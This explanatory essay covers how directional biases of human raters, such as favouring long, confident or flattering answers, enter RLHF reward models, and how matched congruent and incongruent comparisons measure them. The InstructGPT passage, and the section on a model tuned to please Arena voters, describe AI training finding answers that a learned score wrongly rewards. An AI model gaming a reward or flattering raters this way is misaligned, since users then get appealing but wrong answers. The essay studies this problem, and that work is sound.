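# Biases of human raters that persist when the intuitive answer is wrong

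## How human comparisons train AI, and why errors in one direction matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices shape how the AI answers everyone else. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method emerged to handle goals that are hard to specify. Most people can tell which of two replies is clearer, even though nobody has a formula for a clear or tactful reply.

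People who compare answers also end up judging whether the answers are true, and they make mistakes. Some mistakes are random and cancel out, but others consistently favor the same kind of answer, as when many raters prefer a long, confident answer to a short, correct one. Psychologists have studied such biases for decades, often with puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. For AI training, the question is which biases persist when the appealing answer is wrong, and whether anyone can measure or remove them.

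### From a choice to a score

A person, called the rater, compares two answers to a prompt. Many interfaces offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the grades before training and keep only which answer won, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the rater chose. The label is relative, so an AI can still learn something from a pair even if both answers are right or both are wrong. A bias towards wrong answers is easiest to see in pairs where exactly one answer is right.

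A reward model then turns the labels into numbers. It is a second AI model, which learns from the preference pairs to give any answer a single score. The bridge between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

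The log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two scores. When the scores are equal, A wins half the time. When A's score is 1 higher, A wins about 73% of the time, and when it is 2 higher, about 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$, which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score and large when the rejected one does. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is correct, so the reward model learns about truth only through raters' choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", but most preference training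 still relies on it.

The reward model's scores then guide the training of the AI that people will use. The AI writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, made this sequence standard for language models. About 40 contractors supplied the human data by ranking four to nine answers to a prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. In the last stage, the AI answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced human ratings. OpenAI's researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the AI drifted too far from its starting point, because an AI trained hard enough to raise a learned score will find answers that the reward model wrongly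 scores highly.

In early 2023, finishing a language model mostly meant RLHF, which is now one of several stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, such as a sum or a piece of code. They get some preference labels from AI models instead of people, though they mostly don't disclose the proportions. Human comparisons therefore matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where a rater's mistake is hardest to catch.

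### Random error and directional bias

Early work on learning from comparisons did allow for human error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people slip up at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. The modelled probability of choosing clip A is then 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry value, plus 0.05, so it always stays between 5% and 95%.

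This type of error moves every choice closer to an even split but never past it. If A is better, raters still choose it more often than B, and enough labels will show this. But if most raters choose B when A is better, the 2017 model can fit their labels only by giving B the higher score.

A directional bias is an error that leans the same way across raters and items. It calls for different treatment because pooling judgments amplifies whatever lean the raters already have. If 11 raters judge the same pair independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. With 101 raters, the majority is right roughly 98% and 2% of the time, respectively. Condorcet published the mathematics in 1785. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) cautioned that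 a majority vote among teams of human judges can make weakly good judgments strong and weakly bad ones worse.

The same thing happens inside the reward model. When 60% of raters choose the right answer, the score gap that best fits the data is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the right answer. When only 40% do, the gap is about 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. Collecting ten times as many labels makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

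Raters can have this problem even when their average accuracy is well above 50%. If each rater is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, their overall accuracy is 60%, which looks like the safe case above. But a majority vote of 11 raters would be right on nearly all of the first half and only 8% of the second half, or about 54% overall, which is worse than a single rater.

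Agreement between raters does not reveal errors in one direction either. The InstructGPT contractors who produced training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the paper describes as quite high. Suppose that all comparisons are equally hard and that each rater is independently right with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 72.6% when p is about 84% or about 16%. There is no reason to think that the contractors were mostly wrong, but their agreement rate could not have revealed it if they had been.

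The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model that preferences are independent across pairs, with no effects of the individual annotator, and adds that such assumptions often fail in practice. A directional bias can exist even without individual annotator effects, because every rater may share it.

### A question whose intuitive answer is wrong

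*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) contains the best-known example. A bat and a ball together cost 1.10 dollars, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 1.10 dollars and the two together 1.20 dollars. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05.

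The puzzle is useful here because the numbers in the question lead people to err in one direction. People who miss a hard sum usually give many different wrong answers. On this puzzle, Frederick reports that nearly everyone answers either 10 cents, which is wrong, or 5 cents, which is right, and that far fewer people miss a version about a banana and a bagel whose prices do not split so neatly.

The puzzle is easy to turn into a preference pair. The prompt is the question, one answer gives 10 cents and the other gives 5, and the rater picks the better one. Frederick's respondents had to produce the answer themselves, whereas a rater sees the correct answer on the screen, and recognising a good answer is generally easier than writing one. If the 5-cent answer also shows its check (1.05 plus 0.05 makes 1.10), the rater already has most of the solution. The failure rate on the original puzzle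 is therefore a poor guide to how often raters would choose wrongly.

Without the words "more than the ball", the bat would cost one dollar, and the intuitive answer of 10 cents would be correct. Psychologists use such altered versions as controls. *The screen inferiority depends on test format in reasoning and meta-reasoning tasks* uses 16 questions in which intuition and logic conflict, paired with 16 in which they do not. Its multiple-choice format puts 5 cents and 10 cents side by side, much as a preference pair would. Because so many people now know the original puzzle, *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* replaces the bat and ball with a postcard and a pen.

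In AI training, a cue is a feature that can sway a rater whether or not the answer is right. The easy split of 1.10 into a dollar and ten cents is a cue, as are length, a confident tone and agreement with what the user already believes. A pair of answers is congruent when the cue favours the correct answer and incongruent when it favours the wrong one. The same two answers, 10 cents and 5 cents, form an incongruent pair under the original question and a congruent pair under its twin.

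A bias persists on incongruent pairs if the cue still shifts raters' choices, and it prevails if most raters then choose the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of raters choose correctly when neither answer carries the cue. If 65% choose correctly when the wrong answer carries it, the bias persists, but most raters still choose the right answer. If only 40% choose correctly, the bias prevails.

The Bradley-Terry model can quantify this if the cue simply adds to an answer's score. An 80% success rate means the right answer scores 1.39 higher than the wrong one. A cue that adds 0.77 to the wrong answer's score lowers the success rate to 65%, and one that adds 1.79 lowers it to 40%. In the milder case, a majority of 11 raters would still pick the right answer about 85% of the time, so voting helps. But the reward model can still learn to add 0.77 to the score of any answer with the cue. If two answers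 are equally good, it will then give the one with the cue a higher score, and reinforcement learning will push the AI towards including the cue.

### Where the question comes from

Irving and Askell wrote their 2019 paper to persuade social scientists to work on AI safety. They focused mainly on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner, and proposed trying it first with people in all the roles. They listed criteria for suitable questions. The true answer must be known so that success can be measured, and false answers must be plausible, since otherwise the honest debater could win for uninteresting reasons. They noted that these two criteria are in tension, because the first amounts to "not too hard" and the second to "not too easy". Optionally, the task could target a known bias, to see whether judges set it aside once somebody points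 it out. Other criteria are specific to debate, such as that the debaters should know more than the judge and that the judge should be able to check some of the facts.

An incongruent pair with a known answer meets all three of the criteria that carry over to plain comparisons. It is an anchor item, a comparison whose correct answer is known independently of the raters. Irving and Askell admit that testing people on such questions is odd, because developers who have the correct answers could train on them directly and skip the raters. The tests are worth running only if raters' behaviour on questions with known answers is evidence of how they behave on questions with unknown ones. The bat-and-ball problem is a weak case in this respect, because one line of algebra gives the price of the ball. Irving and Askell also worried that simple gambles would make poor material for debate because one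 calculation settles them. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, one of their examples, can't be settled by such a shortcut.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up the problem, which it calls "systematic human error". In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, AISI asks how to design evaluation so that raters' limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots do not feed into training. It credits Irving and Askell for the list of sub-problems, which includes giving raters more time, letting them confer, pooling their answers weighted by confidence, and providing AI assistants. Weighting by confidence may mislead on counterintuitive questions. Frederick's respondents who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the puzzle, while those who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

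AISI restricts the problem to outputs whose quality is knowable in theory, even if no rater can see it at the time, such as code that will fail when somebody runs it. The restriction matters because a preference for long answers is only a bias if there is some fact about which answer is better. AISI also assumes that the AI knows more about the task than its raters do, which rules out the simplest remedy, finding someone who already knows the answer.

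Researchers and developers can respond in three broad ways. They can accept the labels once rating conditions are good, with careful raters who have enough time, clear instructions and a reason to try. They can treat the bias as a quantity that statisticians can estimate and subtract. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews extensions of Bradley-Terry that take this approach, some of which model a rater's competence and some a bias that raters share. Or they can use an AI critic or a debate to help raters who cannot see why the appealing answer is wrong, on the view that neither better conditions nor better statistics will supply the missing reason.

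## How matched comparisons separate a bias from plain difficulty

Accepting, correcting or preventing a bias requires knowing its size, which a high error rate on tricky questions does not show. A rater who guesses at random between two answers is still right half the time. If raters score 55% on pairs in which the wrong answer is longer, length may have misled them, or the questions may have been so hard that they were close to guessing.

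Suppose raters score 55% on questions where the wrong answer is longer. Researchers can test whether length is the cause by giving them the same questions with the right answer longer instead. If the raters still score 55%, length made no difference and the questions were just hard. If they score 85%, length matters a great deal.

Psychologists use this design to study belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants judged an argument's logic correctly 99% of the time when logic agreed with belief and 55% of the time when the two conflicted. Neither figure is informative alone. Someone who judged only by belief would score 100% when the two agree and 0% when they conflict.

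### Solving for quality and cue

The Bradley-Terry model turns the two accuracies into two separate quantities. Let q be how much higher the right answer scores than the wrong one when the cue favours neither, and let g be what the cue adds to the answer that has it. The gap between the scores is then q + g on congruent pairs and q − g on incongruent ones. Since the log-odds of a choice equal the gap,

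$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = q + g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = q - g$$

where $p_c$ and $p_i$ are the shares of correct choices on congruent and incongruent pairs. Adding the equations cancels g, and subtracting them cancels q. Half the sum of the log-odds is therefore q, and half the difference is g.

If raters score 85% on congruent pairs and 55% on incongruent pairs, the log-odds are 1.73 and 0.20. Half the sum, q, is 0.97, which means they would be right about 72% of the time without the cue. Half the difference, g, is 0.77. The bias persists but does not prevail, because q is larger than g. If they scored only 40% on the incongruent pairs, q would fall to 0.66 and g would rise to 1.07, so the bias would prevail.

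| Correct on congruent pairs | Correct on incongruent pairs | q | g | Correct without the cue | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | Guessing |
| 55% | 55% | 0.20 | 0 | 55% | Hard questions, no bias |
| 85% | 55% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 72% | Bias persists |
| 85% | 40% | 0.66 | 1.07 | 66% | Bias prevails |

These estimates need a fair amount of data. With 100 independent judgments of each kind, the 95% margin of error on a g of 0.77 is about ±0.34. Judgments by the same rater or on the same question are not independent, so real studies need more judgments.

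Log-odds matter here because the same cue lowers accuracy by more percentage points on some questions than on others. A g of 0.77 lowers accuracy from 85% to 55% when q is 0.97, but only from 98% to 90% when q is 3. Research on belief bias ran into this problem. Participants' ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones seemed to depend on whether they believed the conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) starts from an earlier finding that this difference may come from using linear statistics, such as analysis of variance, on percentages.

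The earlier finding relied on signal detection theory, which *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains. People say "yes" when an argument seems strong enough to pass an internal threshold. Sensitivity depends on how far apart valid and invalid arguments are in perceived strength, while response bias depends on where the threshold is. In a comparison of two answers, q corresponds to sensitivity and g to a shift in the threshold.

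Log-odds have their own weakness near 100%. The belief-bias scores of 99% and 55% give a g of 2.20, but 98% and 55% would give 1.85. One percentage point near 100% changes the estimate more than several points near 50%, so good test questions have to be hard enough that people also miss some congruent ones.

Some psychologists score each person instead. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* counts a response as biased only if the person misses an item on which belief and logic conflict but solves its twin, on which they agree. This rule excludes people who miss both items, but not people who guess. A guesser shows the biased pattern on an average of one of the test's four pairs. Guessers solve the conflict item and miss its twin just as often, so subtracting those cases would correct the score for guessing.

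Another approach, process dissociation, assumes that intuition and analysis contribute independently. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* describes comparing a congruent condition, in which the two agree, with an incongruent one, in which they conflict. In a common version, a rater works out the answer with probability C and otherwise follows the cue with probability A. Accuracy is then C + (1 − C)A on congruent pairs and C + (1 − C)(1 − A) on incongruent ones. Scores of 85% and 55% give a C of 40% and an A of 75%. For accuracy without the cue, this model predicts the average of the two scores, 70%, while the log-odds model predicts 72%. Pairs in which neither answer has the cue can show which model fits better.

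### Ways of building the pairs

The simplest way to make an incongruent pair is to add a cue to a wrong answer. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* to test AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of human raters. They used prompts with three formatting instructions, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs, so that a program could check which answer complied. They wrote one answer that followed all three and others that broke one, two or three, then gave only the faulty answers an assertive tone. If raters see such a pair with and without the cue, their log-odds of choosing the correct answer drop by g, from q to q − g.

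For open-ended questions, whose answers no program can check, Tripathi and colleagues first had AI judges choose between two answers. They then made the rejected answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The judges switched in about 35% of cases. This is evidence that these cues influence the judges, but it doesn't show how often they cause mistakes, since the rejected answer may have been just as good.

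Researchers can also rewrite both answers so that the cue moves from one to the other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, contains right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, of which three are congruent, three are matched in style and three are incongruent. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement". Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Other researchers have similarly reversed which answer is longer in comparisons that attorneys judged.

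Scores on all three kinds of pairs can test the calculation. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model that scored 87.6% on RM-Bench's congruent pairs, 70.6% on matched pairs and 42.4% on incongruent pairs. The congruent and incongruent scores give a q of 0.82 and a g of 1.13, which imply 69.5% on matched pairs, close to the actual 70.6%. Process dissociation would imply 65.0%. This supports using log-odds, though people may not fit the formula as well. A reward model makes the same choice every time it sees a question, so its percentages reflect differences between questions, while a person's choices can also vary on the same question.

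Another method is to collect many pairs and keep the deceptive ones. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, combined this with deliberate construction in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer does what the prompt asks and the other does not. They took 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data and made 319 adversarial ones, in which the wrong answer often has a better tone or format. They made the adversarial pairs in four ways:

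- For 134 pairs, they looked up a similar but different instruction and used a polished answer to that one as the wrong answer. A weaker model answered the original instruction.
- For 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it.
- For 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad.
- They wrote the other 46 pairs by hand.

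Zeng and colleagues then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders. They discarded any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked and edited the rest by hand.

To test whether people could answer these questions, the researchers gave 80 randomly chosen pairs to two of the paper's authors who had not helped select them. The two agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs and 18 of 20 natural ones. Their overall agreement was 94%, compared with about 63% to 66% in earlier collections of preference data. If the two made independent errors and were more often right than wrong, 95% agreement on the adversarial pairs implies that each was right about 97% of the time.

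So careful experts can recognize most of these answers as wrong. It is less clear how paid raters would do in an ordinary session, because the experts were the paper's own authors, who knew the project's purpose and had a single criterion to apply. LLMBar also has no congruent version of each adversarial pair, so nobody can calculate g from the experts' results.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove style as a cue. They gave GPT-4o difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so their styles were similar. Across the 350 pairs, the right answers averaged 562 tokens (word fragments) and the wrong ones 561.

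When right and wrong answers have the same average length, a preference for length does not raise or lower a judge's overall score, but it can still affect individual verdicts. If the longer answer is right in half the pairs, a judge who always chose it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Scoring the pairs where the right answer is longer separately from those where it is shorter would reveal the preference, although the two groups of questions might also differ in difficulty.

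Psychology problems come with a tempting wrong answer that is known in advance. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, the cognitive reflection questions have four options: the right answer, the intuitive wrong one and two other wrong ones. The last two help to identify careless participants, who will sometimes pick an answer with no intuitive appeal. A preference pair has no such extra options, so a careless rater looks the same as one who doesn't know the answer.

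Some problems suit a two-option format better than others. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* mostly leaves its reflection problems open-ended because intuition suggests a specific number. It offers two choices for questions about base rates (how common something is in general), where intuition suggests only that a probability is high or low. Other researchers have turned tests of cognitive bias into preference pairs to examine reward models.

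### When a cue helps less than it hurts

The formula assumes that a cue adds as much to a right answer as to a wrong one. Testing this requires a third accuracy, from matched pairs, because the other two are used to solve for q and g. The best reward model in Liu and colleagues' 2024 comparison, from Skywork, scored 89.0% on congruent pairs, 74.7% on matched pairs and 46.6% on incongruent pairs. The favoured style therefore raised an answer's log-odds of being chosen by 1.01 when the right answer had it and by 1.22 when the wrong one did.

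Liu and colleagues published these three scores for 20 models. The formula estimates matched accuracy to within about four percentage points for all of them, but its estimate is almost always too low. A model's preferred style therefore seems to hurt accuracy slightly more when the wrong answer has it than it helps when the right answer does. The error is tolerable for cues this strong, where g is often around 1.

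One model, SOLAR, scored 57.5% on the pairs that should have been easy and 69.4% on those that should have been hard, because it preferred shorter and plainer answers. Its g is about −0.26. A researcher may guess wrongly which way a cue will push a given judge, and the calculation can show the mistake only if it includes both kinds of pairs.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the effect of adding a feature to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. The two effects can differ substantially, and Reber and colleagues note that human preferences are often asymmetric as well. The project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* is testing human judges by giving the same type of argument to one side of a debate and then to the other. Its researchers were aiming for a first version by September 2026.

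Even a symmetric g may not describe any actual rater. *When fast logic meets slow belief* raises the possibility that belief bias is an average over people who use different strategies. Scores of 85% and 55% could come from a group in which 40% of raters always know the answer and the other 60% follow the cue three times out of four. They could also come from raters who are all alike. Telling these groups apart requires several judgments from each person. The difference matters to a developer, who could rely on the 40% in the mixed group.

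### Rewrites that change more than the cue

An AI model that rewrites an answer to change one feature often changes others. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they asked it to do. To demonstrate the problem, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel no longer did, and vice versa. The rewriting removed the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made it look as though an opening vowel lowered a reward model's score.

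The researchers address this by rewriting each text twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, and they compare it with the first rewrite instead of the original, so that both texts have had their typos fixed. In the vowel experiment, the estimated effect then stayed near zero, as it should. With several real reward models, the method also gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did.

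Rewriting twice works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, since a rewriter has to add material to lengthen an answer and cut material to shorten it. RM-Bench's chat questions have a related flaw. Their detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong, so the wrong answer still has a slight advantage in length when the styles match.

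It may be impossible to keep quality constant for some cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make answers longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. In one example, the statement that exercise reduces visceral fat, and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, becomes the statement that exercise "supports health". The vague version contains less information, so a rater who rejects it may simply be judging quality. Their standard was the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs per cue, which can show where models differ from people but not where people are wrong.

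Human checks can catch some faulty rewrites. For *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), researchers added something that looked like a citation to answers, and annotators compared the versions with and without it. They checked whether the addition brought in new facts and whether the two versions differed in a number, name, date or yes-or-no conclusion. These checks matter because preferring the version with the citation is not a bias if the citation contains real evidence.

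When psychologists write two versions of a puzzle, the versions can differ in difficulty even if they are nearly equal in length. *A Cue for Rational Reasoning* keeps the number of words, characters and syllables in each pair of puzzles within 10%. But one version of a puzzle about buying and selling a pig also says that the man starts with 80 dollars, which gives people a starting point for the calculation.

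### Errors in the key and in the scoring

If the answer key is wrong, a rater who chooses correctly appears to have been misled by the cue. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, the automatic checker marked some correct solutions as wrong because of minor formatting differences. They had a second model check every solution and removed the cases where the model and the checker disagreed.

Selecting items that raters appear to get wrong raises the share of items with a wrong answer key. Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong and that raters with no bias choose the truly better answer 90% of the time. If researchers keep only the pairs on which a rater disagrees with the key, about a third of those pairs will have a wrong key. The keys for a set of deceptive questions therefore need more careful checking than those for an ordinary set.

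Checking by hand does not settle every case. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from its analysis of LLMBar. The task is to write a witty headline about a study that found spinach can increase intelligence. The preferred answer is a question about whether spinach is the new brain food or "Just Another Leafy Green", and the rejected one is a statement that eating spinach can boost your brain power. A reasonable rater could prefer the rejected headline because it reports the finding more directly.

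For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared pairs of images on 900 test items to verify that the intended choice was clear. They judged only how well each image matched its description and could declare a tie. Allowing ties lets raters report that a question has no clear answer, which a forced choice would hide.

Scoring rules can also create the appearance of a bias. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to an AI judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random would score 25% under this rule, not 50%. Skywork's larger judge scored 57.4%, which looks only a little better than guessing, but it contradicted itself on 18.3% of pairs and was right on about 70% of the rest. Another judge, PandaLM, scored 13%, largely because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

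### Selected items and suspicious raters

Selecting items that a group of raters often got wrong exaggerates that group's error rate. Suppose a panel gives eight independent verdicts on each pair, every verdict has a 60% chance of being right, and no cue has any effect. If researchers keep only the pairs on which at most four verdicts were right, the panel's accuracy on those pairs will be about 43%. It looks as if something misled the panel, but new verdicts on the same pairs would again be right 60% of the time.

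If researchers select pairs because an AI judge got them wrong, a judge that repeats its verdicts will keep getting them wrong. Its score on those pairs is accurate, but is a poor guide to how often it fails elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues caution that their filtering makes LLMBar especially hard for judges based on ChatGPT, which scored around or below 50% on the adversarial pairs. But the filtering doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because a reward model that was trained on human labels and played no part in the filtering scored 38% on the adversarial pairs and 70% on the natural ones.

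JudgeBench has a similar problem because each of its pairs comes from one model's mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs that Tan and colleagues made from GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs they made from its own answers. Part of the drop is probably because Claude's pairs are harder, since GPT-4o also did slightly worse on them than on its own. To avoid this distortion, researchers can select items with one group of raters and test a different group, and include the congruent twin of every item they select.

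Congruent twins also help when raters start to expect tricks. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* uses eight logic problems in which the correct verdict always conflicts with common belief. Someone who noticed the pattern could get all eight right without logic, just by answering against belief. One purpose of the survey was to re-test a finding by Hauser and Schwarz that people do better on tricky tasks after a question that checks whether they are reading the instructions. If a test makes raters more alert than their normal work does, it will underestimate their bias in training data. Mixing a few incongruent pairs into a normal batch would reduce that risk.

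### Comparing answers side by side

The format of a comparison may strengthen a cue. Jeong and colleagues had AI judges either compare two answers directly or score each one separately, with the higher score winning. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, every judge they tested both ways did worse when comparing directly. GPT-3.5 was right 36% of the time in direct comparisons and 52% with separate scores. The gap was smaller for stronger models, at 68% against 78% for GPT-4o-mini and 86% against 88% for GPT-4o. These models are old, so the effect may be even smaller in current ones.

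Jeong and colleagues read the model judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the weaknesses of the answer the judge had chosen. They suggest that comparing answers directly draws attention to superficial differences, as psychologists have found when people compare options. When they had the models assess each answer separately before comparing the two, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 68% to 78%.

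Tripathi and colleagues found the same pattern with open-ended questions. Adding a cue to the rejected answer reversed 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. Separate scoring might have been more stable only because it was less sensitive to any difference. When two answers were designed to be equally good, Llama 3.3 70B gave them identical scores 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 3% of direct comparisons. But low sensitivity cannot explain Jeong and colleagues' result, because separate scores were also more accurate on the adversarial pairs.

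On ordinary questions, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 69% of the time when it compared answers directly and 52% when it scored them separately. The higher agreement may not mean better judgment, though. If the people who supplied the preferences also favoured long or confident answers, a judge with the same bias would agree with them more often. These experiments tested only AI judges, so they do not establish that human raters would make fewer mistakes by scoring answers one at a time.

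## The view that the labels can stand once rating conditions are good

A developer who measures a g of 0.77 in favour of long answers might still decide to train on the labels as they are. The developer might think that the effect comes from careless rating, which calls for better rating rather than a statistical correction, or that people want long answers, so nothing needs fixing. If carelessness is the cause, the effect should disappear when raters take more care, whereas a real preference for long answers should persist.

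### Errors that come from carelessness

A rater can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, tidier or more confident, but may need several minutes to find out which one is right. A rater who is in a hurry, has vague instructions or doesn't know the subject tends to judge by appearance. If that is where the bias comes from, developers can recruit people who know the field, train them on worked examples, tell them to put correctness before presentation, and give them enough time.

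Suppose raters are right 80% of the time when they read both answers properly, whichever answer has the cue, but in 30% of judgments they skim and pick the answer with the cue. Accuracy is then 86% on congruent pairs and 56% on incongruent ones, so g is 0.79. If better conditions cut skimming to 10% of judgments, g falls to 0.29, and without any skimming it is zero. The argument can therefore be tested by checking whether g shrinks towards zero as raters take more care.

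Higher accuracy alone would not confirm this view. For example, raters who score 85% on congruent pairs and 55% on incongruent pairs have a q of 0.97 and a g of 0.77. If they learn more about the subject and q doubles while g stays the same, their accuracy on incongruent pairs rises to 76%. The reward model would still learn just as strong a bias from their labels, even though most developers would be happy with the improvement.

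Some early evidence seemed to favour trusting ordinary people's labels. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the site, reports that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This makes careless voting less likely but doesn't rule out a bias that the experts share. Experiments that vary time, pay and expertise are a more direct test.

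Screening out bad raters can increase g. People who click at random don't favour the cue, so their votes dilute every effect in the data, including the bias. If 30% of judgments are random clicks and the rest come from raters who score 85% and 55%, the measured g is 0.47, and removing the random clicks raises it to 0.77. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes votes from users whose choices look arbitrary. Such a filter makes the rankings less noisy, but it reduces a directional bias only if the people it removes were following the cue.

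### Leanings that are real preferences

The other argument accepts that g might persist however careful the rating is. A longer answer may cover a complication the user forgot to mention, and a warmer one may be easier for a worried user to take. If people value these qualities, they belong in an answer's score. A designer who subtracts them is deciding for everyone who will use the AI that people should want shorter and less warm answers than the ones they chose.

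This charge of paternalism is serious for RLHF because developers turned to human comparisons for goals they couldn't specify themselves. Arena's *FAQ* similarly explains that the site is open to everyone because good evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion", although Arena also adjusts its votes for style.

The adjustment dates from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the organisation that then ran the site. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who wrote it, imagine one model that gives correct but terse answers and another that is weaker on correctness but writes long, nicely formatted ones. Voters may prefer the second, and the ordinary ranking can't show why. So they added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

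$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

Here β is the strength of each AI model, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z starts as the difference in tokens divided by the total, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Headers, bold text and lists have their own terms. A regression estimates β and γ together from the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

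Length mattered far more than formatting. When both were controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

The coefficient γ resembles g, but nobody knows which of Arena's answers were correct. Working through a hard problem step by step makes a model's answer longer and also more likely to be right. If voters choose that answer for its reasoning, the regression may attribute the win to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their analysis as observational. Someone who wants to keep the raw votes can fairly object that style control lowers the scores of some long answers that deserved to win.

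Tone raises the same problem. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users asked for harshness with prompts such as "Roast me". A correction that treated harshness as a flaw would penalize models for doing what those users asked.

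An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone and style. In a statement that month, quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The complaint was about disclosure, and if votes are the final standard, it is hard to see what else Arena could have objected to, since the unadjusted ranking rewards models built to please voters.

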